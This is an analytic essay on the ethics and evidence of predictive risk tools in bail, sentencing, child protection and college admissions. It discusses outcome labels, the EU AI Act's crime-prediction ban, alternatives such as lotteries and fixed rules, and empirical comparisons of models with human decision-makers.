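The oracle question is a good test of whether someone has narrowed a decision far enough. A clerk who sends reminders might ask, "Will this person come to court on Tuesday?" For past defendants, court records show the answer almost exactly. A judge considering detention might ask, "Will this man hurt someone if I send him home with a curfew?" No court record shows that, and an arrest for any offense is a poor substitute.

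In Coston and colleagues' sample answers for child protection, the oracle question is whether the child will suffer harm or neglect in the next year. The available outcomes are a new report to the hotline and removal from the home, the two that Allegheny County's first model predicted. Coston and colleagues acknowledge the weaknesses of both, and add that callers are more likely to report poor families and families of color than other families with the same underlying risk.

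Those answers are frank, but the questions don't set a standard for rejecting a tool, so an agency could write down all the answers and build the tool anyway. Coston and colleagues stress that answering the questions does not justify a tool, and suggest that an independent board could review the answers, as ethics boards review medical research. A board with the power to refuse would help, because developers who have already spent a year on a project are poor judges of whether to abandon it. The board would also need to decide in advance the largest gap it would accept between the oracle's answer and the recorded outcome.

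### How a narrow score can spread

Even after this narrowing, a judge may still have to make the broad decision. *Reforming Pretrial Decision-Making* (Gouldin, 2020) describes a range of options from release without conditions to detention. The law requires judges to choose the least restrictive option that will work, and to detain people only as a last resort. A reliable forecast of missed hearings helps with one part of that choice. For the rest, the judge must rely on an unaided impression of how dangerous the defendant is, which may be no easier to defend than a bad label.

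The forecast may also influence parts of the decision where it is irrelevant. Judges confused flight with danger long before risk tools existed. Gouldin cites research finding that most state judges considered danger much more often than flight, although some states claimed to treat flight as the main concern. In experiments by Fishbane and colleagues, members of the public were more likely than prosecutors and defense lawyers to think that people miss court on purpose. A judge who shares that belief might treat a high chance of missing court as a sign of bad character.

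Koepke recounts that New Jersey's court rules once let a judge treat the pretrial program's recommendation against release, which was based partly on a risk tool, as enough evidence to overcome the legal presumption of release. The state's supreme court decided to revise the rule because it suggested that a judge could detain someone on the recommendation alone.

Judges may also give less weight to harms that nobody scores. A judge may see a defendant's chance of rearrest as a number, but hear about the job he would lose if jailed only if his lawyer mentions it. Koepke wanted California's rules to make courts consider what jail does to defendants, including its effects on employment and the pressure to plead guilty. Scores plausibly crowd out other concerns, but this is hard to demonstrate, because judges may have neglected these harms before they had any scores.

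### Whether the safeguards hold

The usual safeguards are instructions to judges. A rule can require a hearing before any detention, forbid judges from detaining someone on a score alone, or make them read a warning that rearrest is not the same as danger. Koepke also suggests presenting scores as chances of success instead of failure. The foundation that developed the PSA agrees that detention should require a hearing. But a judge who has seen a high score can still hold a hearing, give other reasons and detain the defendant. Nobody could tell from the record how much the score mattered.

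There is little direct evidence that such instructions work. California's instructions were never tested under the law they were written for, because voters rejected the law in 2020. New Jersey's jails held far fewer people before trial after the state adopted a risk tool, but Liu and colleagues note that the effects of such tools are hard to separate from those of other reforms. A court system could test a warning by randomly including it with half of the scores and comparing the decisions.

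The history of bail gives some reason for pessimism. Its traditional legal purpose was narrow, to make sure defendants came back to court. Gouldin cites studies going back to 1927 which found that judges also kept people they considered dangerous in jail by setting bail those people could not pay. In 2014 New Mexico's supreme court ordered the release of a murder defendant whom a judge had held on a $250,000 bond without evidence to justify it. According to Schnacke, the court acknowledged that other judges might be doing the same, and that judges who follow the law can face media attacks and trouble at elections.

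An eligibility net should be harder to evade than a warning because it limits what a judge may do, not just what the judge should consider. But a judge who can't openly detain a shoplifter with a high score can still set bail at $5,000, so a legislature that adopts a net must also forbid bail that defendants can't afford.

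## Refusing to predict

If a court doubts that its judges will use a narrow score only for what it predicts, it can stop using scores. People who call for this may want to reject a particular label, machine-learned predictions about individuals, or the use of any forecast as a reason to treat someone worse, and each of these positions needs its own argument.

| What the institution refuses | What it may still do | Would a perfect label answer the objection? |
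|---|---|---|
| A particular label, such as arrest for any offense | Predict a better outcome | Yes |
| Machine-learned predictions about individuals | Let a judge estimate the danger at a hearing | In part |
| Any forecast as a reason to treat someone worse | Act on what the person has already done | No |

A perfect label here means a correct record of what the institution cares about, for everyone whose outcome it could observe. Refusing a particular label takes the least argument, because one only has to show that that label fails. Allegheny County, for example, stopped using its screening tool to predict new reports but kept predicting foster placements.

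### The case against predictive optimization

In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Angelina Wang, Sayash Kapoor, Solon Barocas and Arvind Narayanan argue against predictive optimization, which they define as using machine learning to predict a person's future outcome and making a decision about that person based on the prediction. For example, a college might use machine learning to predict applicants' first-year grades and admit applicants based on those predictions. The definition excludes a college that admits everyone above a fixed test score, because it uses no machine learning. It also excludes a college that trains a model to copy its admissions officers, because the model doesn't predict a future outcome.

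To find real examples, the researchers read 387 texts, including news stories, research papers and descriptions of data science competitions. They found 47 applications and chose eight that were widely used, had serious consequences and had enough documentation. The eight predict reoffending (COMPAS), child maltreatment (the Allegheny tool), job performance, dropping out of school, loan repayment, suicide, medical need and life insurance risk. *AI cannot predict the future. But companies keep trying (and failing)*, a summary for general readers, reports that the researchers also read over 100 papers on the failings of such systems and chose seven objections.

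| Objection | Example | With a perfect label |
|---|---|---|
| A good prediction may not lead to a good decision | A student who will drop out to move to another city gains little from extra help | Remains |
| The label differs from the construct | Sales figures leave out whether a salesperson is polite | Disappears |
| The model scores people unlike those in its data | In some places that use the PSA, violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in its training data | Remains |
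| Lives are hard to predict | A model with two features did nearly as well as COMPAS, which had access to 137 | Remains |
| Errors differ between groups | COMPAS wrongly scored Black defendants as high-risk more often than white defendants | Shrinks |
| People cannot challenge the decision | Defendants cannot correct errors in the criminal history that COMPAS uses | Remains |
| People adapt to the score | Applicants fill their resumes with words from the job description | Shrinks |

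A perfect label would remove any gap in errors that comes from biased arrest records. But if two groups really reoffend at different rates, an imperfect score that means the same thing for both groups cannot also give them equal rates of false alarms. People could also still manipulate the features, though not the label itself. For example, the COMPAS questionnaire includes a question about whether a hungry person has a right to steal, and most defendants can guess the best answer.

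Most of the objections to prediction would therefore remain even with a perfect label, but they are mainly reasons to build a tool differently. A developer could run an experiment to see who benefits, collect local data, use a model simple enough to explain, and pay staff to hear appeals. Wang and colleagues reply that these repairs give up much of the speed and low cost that made prediction attractive. That is a strong argument against the products on sale, but it does not rule out a slow, expensive tool. The mismatch between label and construct is harder to fix with money, because a college cannot learn what merit is from any amount of data.

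*Against Predictive Optimization* applies seven objections to eight cases and rates its evidence as concrete for 22 of the 56 combinations and partial or circumstantial for the other 34. COMPAS and the Allegheny tool account for 12 of the 22 concrete ratings. The paper attributes many of the gaps to secrecy, which is reasonable, since outsiders can't document the faults of a tool that its owner won't describe. But its authors chose both the cases and the objections, so their finding that every objection applies to every case can't show how often such tools fail in general.

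"Against Predictive Optimization" concludes that predictive optimization is "presumptively illegitimate". It argues that before anyone uses a tool, its developers should have to show, using a list of 27 questions, that it avoids the seven faults the paper identifies. At present, civil society groups have to show that a tool does harm. The standard of proof would be higher when a government uses the tool, when the consequences are severe, when people can't go elsewhere, and when the tool assigns burdens such as jail rather than opportunities such as college places. A travel agency that predicts who wants a vacation would have little to prove.

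Putting the burden on developers is reasonable when a court wants to jail people, but doing so does not show that the court would decide better without the tool. Defenders of prediction say that judges do worse on their own. The authors accept that a flawed system may be legitimate if every alternative, including shutting it down, would cause other serious harm.

### A driving license for West Dakota

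The paper illustrates its argument with an invented state, West Dakota, that drops its minimum driving age. Applicants take a driving test, and a model then predicts whether they would have an accident within a year. The state expects to cut accidents among teenage drivers by 15 percent while licensing 10 percent more teenagers.

Accidents fall at first. But wealth and neighborhood predict accidents, so poorer teenagers fail more often, and some families move to improve a child's score. Parents can't plan when to buy a car. Teenagers who pass believe they are safe drivers and take more risks. Teenagers who fail get bullied by classmates, and they can't appeal effectively because nobody can tell them why they failed.

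The label causes only one of the problems in the story. Accidents are rare, so the developers used speeding violations as the label instead, and the model works less well than the state expected. Perfect accident data would fix that, but parents still couldn't plan and a rejected teenager still wouldn't know what to change.

The ordinary age limit for driving also relies on a forecast. States keep 14-year-olds off the road because they expect them to crash, and the limit excludes careful 14-year-olds along with reckless ones. Its advantages are that everyone knows the rule in advance and everyone eventually reaches the age. The example therefore supports fixed rules over individual predictions, but not a ban on forecasts. It is also hypothetical, and a real state might decide that fewer deaths justified some confusion about when to buy a car.

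### Bias audits and unstated goals

Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, argues that critics of algorithms have focused too much on whether the algorithms treat groups equally. In his view, fairness is a property of the whole decision-making system, including its staff, appeals and budget, so a statistic about the algorithm is not enough to determine whether the system is fair.

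He gives hiring software as an example. Vendors advertise that their products have passed bias audits, but as far as he knows, none has let outsiders test whether its scores predict good work. One video interview tool scored the same video much higher after someone digitally added a bookshelf to the background. A tool that scored applicants at random could pass a bias audit, but the employer would have no good reason to give rejected applicants.

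Narayanan also offers an explanation for why institutions find it hard to choose a label. In 1959 Charles Lindblom, who studied public administration, observed that officials learn what they value by comparing actual policies and choosing among them, rather than by agreeing on their values first and then finding a policy to serve them. A dean may clearly prefer one list of admitted students to another without being able to say how many grade points hardship is worth. But a developer needs to know the goal before training the model.

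If Lindblom is right, carelessness alone doesn't explain why a college can't define merit. The college could train several models on different labels and let the deans compare the students each model would admit. Narayanan similarly suggests that officials may have to set goals while they build and evaluate models. He considers the question of which systems anyone should build vitally important but somewhat blunt. He doesn't want to abandon prediction, and he wants more research on combining models with rules and human discretion.

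### Judging people on what they have done

Narayanan asks whether it would be just to use COMPAS if journalists had found no racial gap in its errors. Some writers would still object to jailing people for crimes they have not committed, which the criminologist Lucia Zedner calls "precrime". Narayanan cites the legal scholar Bernard Harcourt and the philosopher Antony Duff for the view that this fails to respect people as responsible agents and turns justice toward keeping people locked up. The argument can be set out in four steps:

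1. An adult can choose whether to commit a crime.
2. Until the person acts, the choice is still open.
3. A state that jails someone because similar people often choose badly treats the choice as already made.
4. So the state fails to treat that person as someone who could choose well.

Better data would not help, because even a very accurate forecast concerns something the person has not yet done.

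The presumption of innocence is often part of this argument. On a narrow reading, it forbids the state to punish people for a crime before proving that they did it. Courts can then say that detention before trial is prevention, not punishment. That distinction seems weak given how detainees experience jail. Narayanan cites a study that compared how people experienced jail before trial and prison after conviction and concluded that pretrial detention is "inextricably punitive". On a broader reading, the state must also presume that people will obey the law in future, which would rule out detaining anyone because of a forecast.

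The usual reply is that states already restrict people because of forecasts. A health officer can quarantine a traveler who may have caught a deadly virus, even though the traveler has done nothing wrong and is probably healthy. A state can refuse a driving license to someone whose seizures make driving unsafe. Anyone who accepts these measures must accept that a forecast is sometimes a reason to treat someone worse.

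Defenders of the moral argument can answer that a virus spreads without anyone deciding that it should, while a crime usually requires a decision. This is only partly convincing, because the traveler could also decide to stay home, and the state doesn't always trust people to do so. But quarantine is usually short, ends when the person is no longer a risk, and carries no blame. A state that detained defendants on similar terms would hold them somewhere better than a jail and pay their lost wages.

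Quarantine also has a much better prediction label than dangerousness does. A laboratory can confirm an infection, and nearly everyone agrees on what counts as one. The comparison shows that a state may sometimes confine people based on a forecast, but not that it can forecast dangerousness the way it forecasts infection.

The moral argument is weaker outside criminal law. A child protection agency that refused to forecast could not intervene over exposed wiring until a child had been hurt by it. Colleges could more easily refuse to forecast by rewarding only applicants' past achievements, but they would have to stop selecting for promise.

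### Refusals in the United States

In the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *Pretrial Risk Assessments*, 119 organizations, including the American Civil Liberties Union and the NAACP, call for courts to end secured money bail and release most defendants without using risk tools. They argue that the tools threaten to worsen racial disparities and make courts look more impartial than they are. They add that no algorithm can determine how much risk justifies detention, because that is a political question. Like Koepke, they would let courts that still use the tools use them only to support release. They would also let a judge detain someone who poses a specific danger to a particular person, so they still accept some forecasts.

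Oregon introduced its Safety at Screening Tool, modeled on Allegheny's, in 2018 and later stopped using it. The tool estimated the chance that a child would enter foster care or be the subject of a later investigation. It used only the agency's own child welfare records and included a "fairness correction" for racial bias. Willamette Week's *Oregon Department of Human Services Ends Its Use of Child Abuse Risk* (2022) reports that hotline workers could use their discretion about which cases to investigate.

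In May 2022, weeks after the Associated Press published an investigation of the Allegheny tool, Oregon told its staff to stop using its screening algorithm at the end of June. The state said it wanted to reduce disparities in which families it investigated. Ho and Burke (2022) report in *Oregon dropping AI tool used to help decide child abuse cases* that a spokesman said the algorithm could not be used with the state's new screening process and declined to explain the decision further. Inadequate data also led the state to pause a model for deciding when foster children could return home. It never built three others it had considered, including one to predict deaths and severe injuries.

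Officials did not say foster placement was the wrong outcome to predict. The withdrawal shows that an agency can give up such a tool, but it is weak evidence for any particular argument against prediction. It also doesn't show whether children or families fared better afterward.

### The EU ban on predicting crime

Article 5(1)(d) of the European Union's AI Act bans selling, deploying or using an AI system to assess a person's risk of committing a crime based solely on profiling or on the person's traits and characteristics. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate someone. The article exempts systems that help a human assess whether someone was involved in a crime, if that assessment is already based on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to the crime.

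*Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, dates the ban to February 2, 2025, and notes that the official guidelines are not binding. Those guidelines, *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*, give examples of what the ban covers, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* summarizes what the ban leaves out.

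| System | Position under the ban |
|---|---|
| Predicts terrorism from age, nationality, address, type of car and marital status | Presumably banned |
| Scores children for future violence partly by the risk scores of siblings and friends | Probably banned |
| Helps police assess a suspect already linked to a crime by verifiable facts | Allowed |
| Predicts where in a city crime will happen, without profiling individuals | Allowed |
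| Predicts administrative offenses | Allowed |
| Serves only national security | Outside the whole Act |

The scope of the ban depends largely on the word "solely". The European Commission says in its guidelines that other elements can take a system outside the ban only if they are "real, substantial and meaningful", and leaves this to case-by-case assessment. A bail tool that relies on convictions and pending charges would be more likely to fall outside the ban than one that relies on addresses and cars. The guidelines cite OxRec, the Dutch probation tool with the swapped formulas, in a footnote to a sentence about the opportunities crime prediction offers.

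The stated reason for the ban is that the state should judge people on their actual behavior. Taken seriously, that principle would exclude many predictions that the article allows. Whether a prediction is banned depends mainly on the evidence that goes into it. The ban contains no test of whether the recorded outcome is a good measure of crime, so a developer could add verifiable facts and still train the model on arrests.

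Article 5(1)(c), on social scoring, comes closer to child protection. One of the European Commission's examples of a banned system profiles families using parents' mental health, unemployment and social behavior, and leads an agency to take children away even over missed doctors' appointments or traffic fines. That system is banned because it uses unrelated data and leads to a harsh response, so an agency that used relevant records and acted proportionately could still score families.

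In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act to also ban AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images without consent. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law, shows no change to the wording on crime prediction. Crime-risk tools not covered by the crime-prediction ban count as "high-risk" and must meet other requirements. The amendment delayed these requirements from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

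### Fixed rules

An institution that refuses to predict still has to make decisions, and it can do so with rules that sort people into categories, as US officials did with the first COVID-19 vaccines. *Against Predictive Optimization* describes how they gave priority to older people, who were at the most risk, but also to health workers, partly as a reward for their courage. A model trained to predict deaths would not have taken that courage into account. People could understand the rules, argue about them and work out roughly when their turn would come.

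Rules had drawbacks too. Narayanan cites a study arguing that vaccinating the most socially active people first would have saved far more lives than starting with the oldest. Officials also had to decide who counted as an "essential worker", a term about as disputable as "merit". But that dispute at least took place in public, and people such as supermarket cashiers could take part without knowing any statistics.

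In child protection, an agency that gives up its predictive algorithm still has to work with an undefined construct. Oregon replaced its algorithm with Structured Decision Making, a standardized approach that many other agencies use, but any such approach must apply the state's definition of abuse. The Bipartisan Policy Center analyzed that definition and identified "negligent treatment" and "threatened harm" as the hardest types to define. Together they account for over 80 percent of maltreatment incidents in Oregon. Neglect made up 35.4 percent in 2022, which leaves roughly 45 percent or more for threatened harm. As its name suggests, threatened harm is largely about what may happen next, so identifying it still involves a forecast.

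More detailed rules would leave less to judgment, but they can't cover everything. Narayanan describes how a Facebook moderator tried to remove a photo of a Black child among white relatives because the caption implied that the child was their pet. Her manager refused, apparently because no rule covered an insult that depended on the picture and caption together.

### Individual hearings

The civil rights groups would replace risk scores with a prompt hearing at which the defendant has a lawyer. The prosecution would have to show, by clear and convincing evidence, a substantial risk that the defendant will flee or, where the law allows courts to consider danger, a credible danger to an identified person. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights rejects the "amorphous notion" of community safety as a test.

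This narrows the construct considerably. If a man has sent his former partner death threats and bought a gun, witnesses can testify to both facts, and his lawyer can challenge them in a way that nobody can challenge a score of 5 out of 6. The judge still has to forecast whether the man will act and decide what makes a danger credible, but the dispute is now about one man and one possible victim.

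The narrower test also leaves some people out. A man who often attacks strangers outside bars may be more likely to hurt someone than the man who sent the threats, but nobody can name his next victim. A legislature that wants to detain him has to widen the test, which brings it closer to "dangerousness".

Hearings are less practical for colleges. A half-hour interview with each of 5,000 applicants would take 2,500 hours, and the interviewers would still need to know what they were looking for.

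### Lotteries among the eligible

A college can instead set a minimum standard and choose at random among those who meet it. Wang and colleagues suggest such partial lotteries for college places and research grants, because institutions often can't tell in advance who will succeed. If 2,000 of the 5,000 applicants could manage the work and the college has 1,000 places, a lottery gives each of the 2,000 a 50% chance.

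The college gives up some predictive accuracy, but perhaps not much. If predicted and actual grades correlate at 0.3 among the eligible applicants and are normally distributed, admitting the half with the best predictions would raise the average grade by:

0.3 × 0.80 = 0.24 standard deviations

The 0.80 is how far the average of the top half lies above the overall average, in standard deviations. If grades have a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the gain is 0.12 points. The gain in merit would probably be smaller, because grades only partly measure it.

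The minimum standard still involves a judgment of merit, but one that is easier to defend, because whether someone can manage the work is a narrower question than how much they deserve a place. If the college raised the standard until only 1,100 people qualified, it would be ranking applicants again and using the lottery to hide it. A lottery also ignores differences among applicants who meet the standard. Dev, who earned good grades while caring for his sick father, could fairly complain that his effort earned him only entry to the lottery.

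Courts can't use this method to decide whom to jail. Its authors doubt that lotteries suit bail decisions, where equal treatment matters more. Few people would accept drawing lots to decide which of two equally risky defendants goes home.

### Help for everyone, or for whole schools

If an institution can offer something to everyone, it does not have to rank anyone. Narayanan points out that developers usually treat the amount of help as fixed, although the money spent on the model could pay for more help. He cites research by Juan Carlos Perdomo showing that, under certain conditions, wider access does more good than better targeting.

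Suppose a school district has $100,000 for tutoring at $500 per student, and 30 percent of students need it. Without a model, the district can tutor 200 students chosen at random, 60 of whom need it. With a model, 60 percent of the students selected need it. If the model costs $20,000, the district can tutor 160 students and reach 96 who need it. If it costs $60,000, the district can tutor only 80 and reach 48. The model is worth buying only if it costs less than $50,000, and that break-even price is lower if the model's label is a poor measure of need.

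The district could also choose whole schools, for example by tutoring everyone at the three schools with the highest dropout rates. It would then make no forecast about any individual student, and random errors in the records would partly cancel out across hundreds of students. However, a struggling student at a school with a low dropout rate would get no tutoring, and the district would still have to decide whether dropping out is the right measure of need. Choosing by group is much easier to defend when the group receives help than when it bears a burden. The EU's ban still allows police to predict which streets will have the most crime, but patrols sent there will watch everyone who lives there.

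For pretrial detention, the closest equivalent is releasing nearly everyone, as the civil rights groups want. For child safety, it would be offering childcare, rent money or treatment to any family that asks. This could prevent some harm without anyone defining an unsafe home. But a hotline would still receive calls about children with bruises, and someone would have to decide whether each child could stay at home.

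## Comparing predictions with human decisions

If someone has to decide whether a bruised child can stay at home, it matters how well that person would decide without a model. In 1974, the psychiatrist A. Louis McGarry made a similar point when he answered a colleague's worries about predictions of danger by asking who could do better. As described earlier, Steadman replied that being the best predictor was not enough.

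McGarry applied a relative standard, under which a method of prediction is acceptable if no available method does better. Steadman applied an absolute standard, under which a method must be accurate enough to justify what the institution does with it. Suppose that 8 percent of the defendants whom judges detain as dangerous would have seriously injured someone, and that a model could pick out a group in which 12 percent would have. The model is better than the judges, but if the law requires a 30 percent chance of serious injury, neither method justifies detention and the court should release both groups.

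The relative standard is usually enough when an institution has to choose somebody. A child protection agency that can visit only three in ten reported families has to select them by some method, so it should use the best one it has. The absolute standard applies when the institution could leave everyone alone and needs a good reason to intervene. A court needs both standards because it has to know whether any forecast is good enough to justify jailing someone and, if several are, which one is best.

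### The argument from the human alternative

McGarry's question is the basis of the main reply to people who want institutions to stop using predictive models:

1. A court or agency will make the decision with or without a model.
2. Whoever makes it has to forecast what will happen.
3. A forecast needs a label, even if the label exists only in someone's head.
4. Nobody else can see that label, and different people use different ones.
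5. A stated label that applies to everyone is better, even if it is imperfect.
6. So the court or agency should use a model with a stated label.

*Against Predictive Optimization* criticizes prediction but accepts that human judgment is noisy, costly, biased and arbitrary, since a judge doesn't have to state even vague goals. However, it argues that real models rarely have the advantages of ideal ones.

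A court will decide with or without a model, but the alternative to a model isn't always one person's unaided judgment. Liu and colleagues use the term "bureaucratic counterfactual" for what an organization would do without a model, which is often to apply rules about categories of people. A model that outperforms a tired caseworker may not outperform a simple rule. Some decisions also depend on more than a forecast. When sentencing someone, a judge also considers how much that person is to blame for what they have already done.

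There is good evidence that people use one word, such as "dangerous", for different labels without saying so. Steadman tabulated the reasons psychiatrists gave in 149 court reports for finding a defendant dangerous. The most common, in 56 percent of reports, was delusional or impaired thinking after the arrest. Only 17 percent cited actual or alleged assaults before the arrest, while 15 percent cited a risk of suicide and 7 percent cited problems managing the defendant.

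Some officials may be predicting which decisions will get them into trouble, rather than which people are dangerous. Steadman describes an Albany newspaper editorial that questioned whether state officials who could not recognize dangerous patients should keep their jobs. It appeared after two men released from hospital or prison were accused of killings. Keeping a harmless patient locked up does not lead to that kind of news story. Albright (2024) studied bail judges who received an algorithm's recommendations in some cases but not others. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 50 percent. Albright attributes this to judges having less to fear from a visible mistake if they could point to the recommendation.

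A stated label is easier to criticize than a hidden one, but it isn't necessarily better. Suppose half of a court's judges treat any likely arrest as a danger and the other half count only violence. A tool that predicts any arrest could make the court more consistent by making the second group's decisions worse. In most courts the judge still makes the final decision, so the judge's own label still affects the outcome.

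### Formulas and clinicians

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared clinicians' predictions with those of statistical formulas. In nearly all of them, the formula did at least as well as the clinicians. In 2000 William Grove and colleagues reviewed 136 such studies and found that formulas were about 10 percent more accurate on average. Formulas were substantially better in 33 to 47 percent of the studies, depending on the analysis, and clinicians were substantially better in 6 to 16 percent.

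In 2013, Nathan Kuncel and colleagues found a larger gap in hiring. When experts combined information about applicants in their heads, their assessments correlated 0.28 with later job performance. Combining the information with a formula raised the correlation to 0.44.

These reviews strongly support the relative claim, as long as the people and the formulas were both trying to predict the outcome the researchers used. If a doctor and a formula both estimate how long a patient will live, the date of death is a fair test. Job performance is a less certain test because researchers usually measure it by a supervisor's rating. The hiring result may show only that formulas are better at predicting supervisors' opinions.

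Formulas do not always predict better than people. *Against Predictive Optimization* cites a study by Julia Dressel and Hany Farid in which COMPAS was no more accurate or fair than people with little or no expertise in criminal justice. The participants learned after each case whether they were right. When Zhiyuan Lin and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2020 without this feedback, algorithms did better than people. Judges rarely get feedback this quickly, and they get none about how a defendant they jailed would have behaved if released.

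### Bail in New York City

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg et al., 2018), the best-known comparison of judges with a model, used records of about 758,000 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. Its model predicted who would miss court. This was a sensible label because New York law, unlike the law in most states, required judges to consider only that risk and not danger.

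Judges released almost half of the 1 percent of defendants with the highest predicted risk, and 56 percent of those released then missed court. In a simulation, using the model to choose whom to release reduced missed court dates by up to 24.7 percent without changing the share of defendants jailed, or reduced the jailing rate by up to 41.9 percent without increasing missed dates.

Following the model's predictions would have meant releasing some people whom judges jailed, and nobody knew whether those people would have come to court, a problem called selective labels. One test avoided this problem by using only people whom judges had released. The court assigned cases to judges more or less at random, so lenient and strict judges saw similar defendants. Suppose lenient judges release 90 of every 100 defendants and strict judges release 80. The researchers start with the lenient judges' 90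 and treat the 10 with the highest predicted risk as jailed. Records show how the other 80 behaved, so the researchers can compare them with the 80 whom the strict judges released.

The model did better than the strict judges in this test, but the test covers only the choice of whom to jail among people a lenient judge would release. For the larger simulation, the researchers had to assume that jailed defendants would have behaved much like released defendants with similar records, and checked how much the results depended on this assumption.

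A judge who releases someone likely to miss court may have another aim. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore checked whether using their model to reduce missed court dates would increase crime or racial disparities. They found that the model could reduce every category of crime they examined, including violent crime, while also reducing racial disparities in who went to jail. They could not check for aims that the data did not record, such as keeping a parent with their children.

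Rambachan and Ludwig note in *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data* (2024) that people, even experienced judges, find this kind of prediction enormously difficult. In a separate paper, Rambachan estimated that at least 20 percent of the city's judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct, according to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*. His method allows judges to have different aims, including ones that depend on a defendant's race and age, and counts a mistake only when such aims cannot explain a judge's decisions. The figure is a minimum, so it does not show that the other judges predict well.

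### Sentencing in Virginia

Kleinberg's simulation replaced judges with a model, but most courts give judges a score and let them decide. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, studied what happened when Virginia did this for sentencing in the early 2000s, partly to keep low-risk people convicted of nonviolent felonies out of jail and prison. The tool recommended an alternative to incarceration for anyone who scored below a cutoff, so they compared people just below it with people just above it. Those just below were 6 percentage points less likely to be incarcerated, and their sentences were about 23 percent shorter.

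The scores clearly influenced judges, though fewer than half of the people recommended for an alternative received one. To find the overall effect, Stevenson and Doleac compared changes over time for defendants eligible for a score and those who were not. The share of nonviolent offenders sent to jail or prison stayed the same. They found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and judges seemed to use the scores less as time passed.

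Age explains part of this result. Young people reoffend more, so they get higher scores, but judges have long treated youth as a reason for leniency because they think young people are less to blame. After judges began receiving the scores, young defendants' chance of incarceration rose by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants, and it would have risen by 15 points if judges had followed every recommendation. Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in the published version of the study, conclude that following the recommendations strictly would have reduced incarceration overall but led to longer sentences for the young.

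Whether the judges misused the tool depends on the label used to evaluate their decisions. If success means less reoffending with the same number of people in prison, they probably lost some of the tool's benefit by being lenient with young defendants. But if sentences should also reflect blame, they may have been correcting the tool. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that earlier studies overestimated judges' prediction errors because they overlooked this leniency. Rambachan's method addresses part of that criticism for New York, since it allows for judges treating young defendants differently.

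The Virginia study also weakens the claim that a stated label applies evenly to everyone. Racial disparities grew in the courts where the scores had the most influence, partly because Black defendants had higher scores and partly because judges were more lenient with white defendants than with Black defendants who had the same high score.

### Two trials in child protection

A randomized trial can show whether people decide better with a score than without one. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) describes a trial that ran in a large Colorado county from November 2020 to March 2022 and covered 4,681 children. Teams of about five workers met each weekday morning to decide which new reports to investigate, and chose about 30 percent. The tool was similar to Allegheny's and also predicted foster placement. The trial randomly assigned families to have their scores shown to the team or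 hidden, and kept a family in the same group if someone reported it again.

Grimon and Mills measured harm using hospital records that the tool's developers did not have. They counted six kinds of visit associated with abuse or neglect, such as injuries and avoidable emergency visits, and averaged them into an index. The table shows how several labels changed when teams could see the tool's scores.

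| Label used to keep score | Change | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital harm index | −0.05 standard deviations | 0.046 |
| Hospital visits for injuries | −21% | 0.068 |
| Hospital visits with a diagnosis of maltreatment | −16% | 0.585 |
| New reports from police | −12.5% | 0.20 |
| New reports from school staff and other educators | +7.6% | 0.47 |

This is better evidence than a comparison that relies on the agency's own records, but it isn't conclusive. The researchers chose the six kinds of visit before the trial, but not how to combine them. Other ways of combining them gave similar results, though the weakest had a p-value of 0.10. The trial was too small to show whether removals changed.

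The benefit did not come from following the scores. Teams that saw them investigated about as many children overall as teams that didn't, and no more of those with high scores. They seem to have made better choices in other ways. Later hospital records showed less harm among the children they decided not to investigate, and investigators found injuries on about 11 percent of the children they visited, compared with 6 percent without the scores. Notes from the meetings suggest that a summary of the family's history helped workers focus on what had changed and on the new allegation, which the model didn't use.

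Grimon and Mills also estimated what would have happened if the county had investigated the 30 percent of children with the highest scores. Even under assumptions that favored the model, this rule would have done no better than workers who could see the scores, and it would have led to more investigations of Hispanic and low-income children. The trial therefore supports giving workers a score as extra information, but not replacing their judgment with a stated label, which the argument from the human alternative seems to recommend.

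The other trial, by Baron and colleagues, covered 4,752 referrals over 14 months in Northampton County. Supervisors who saw a score increased foster placements among the highest-risk children and arranged more services for them. Later reports of maltreatment fell, and the researchers found no evidence that racial disparities grew.

Fewer reports may mean fewer mistreated children, but reports are a weak label for mistreatment. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services stopped predicting new reports because high scores could reflect things other than serious abuse and neglect. Placing more children in foster care could also reduce reports, even if some of those children had been safe at home, because neighbors would no longer see them there and report concerns. In Colorado, new reports fell by only about 5 percent, which could easily have been due to chance. If Grimon and Mills had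 measured only reports, they would have missed most of the evidence that the tool helped.

### Who keeps score?

Comparing a model's predictions with human decisions requires a label to judge both against, which is a problem for the argument from the human alternative. If no label for dangerousness is defensible, a comparison can't show that a model predicts dangerousness better than a judge does. Using rearrest as the label assumes that it is a good measure of danger, which the critics deny.

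Using later arrests to compare a model's decisions with a judge's favors a model trained on arrests. Suppose a court can detain only one of two defendants. One is likely to trespass again in a heavily policed neighborhood. The other has beaten his partner, who is too frightened to call the police. The judge detains the violent man, and the model picks the trespasser. If the trespasser is later arrested and the violent man is not, the comparison counts the model as right and the judge as wrong, even though the judge made the better choice.

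If no label can show that the model identifies dangerous people better than judges do, people who defend judges can't use one to show that judges do it equally well. Judges may look better than they are because some of their mistakes are never observed. Steadman noted that psychiatrists' record of predicting too much violence looked "practically unblemished", because the harmless people they detained never had a chance to prove them wrong.

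The objection is weaker when the label used for evaluation comes from a different source than the label used for training. In Colorado, for example, a tool trained on foster placements was tested against hospital records. Someone who thinks neglect matters most could still reject hospital records as a basis for evaluation.

### Doing better on every label

Researchers can best avoid having to choose one correct label by listing every label that any party to the dispute could reasonably accept and checking whether one method does better on all of them. If one does, a prosecutor who worries about missed hearings and a defense lawyer who thinks only violence matters could both prefer it, for different reasons.

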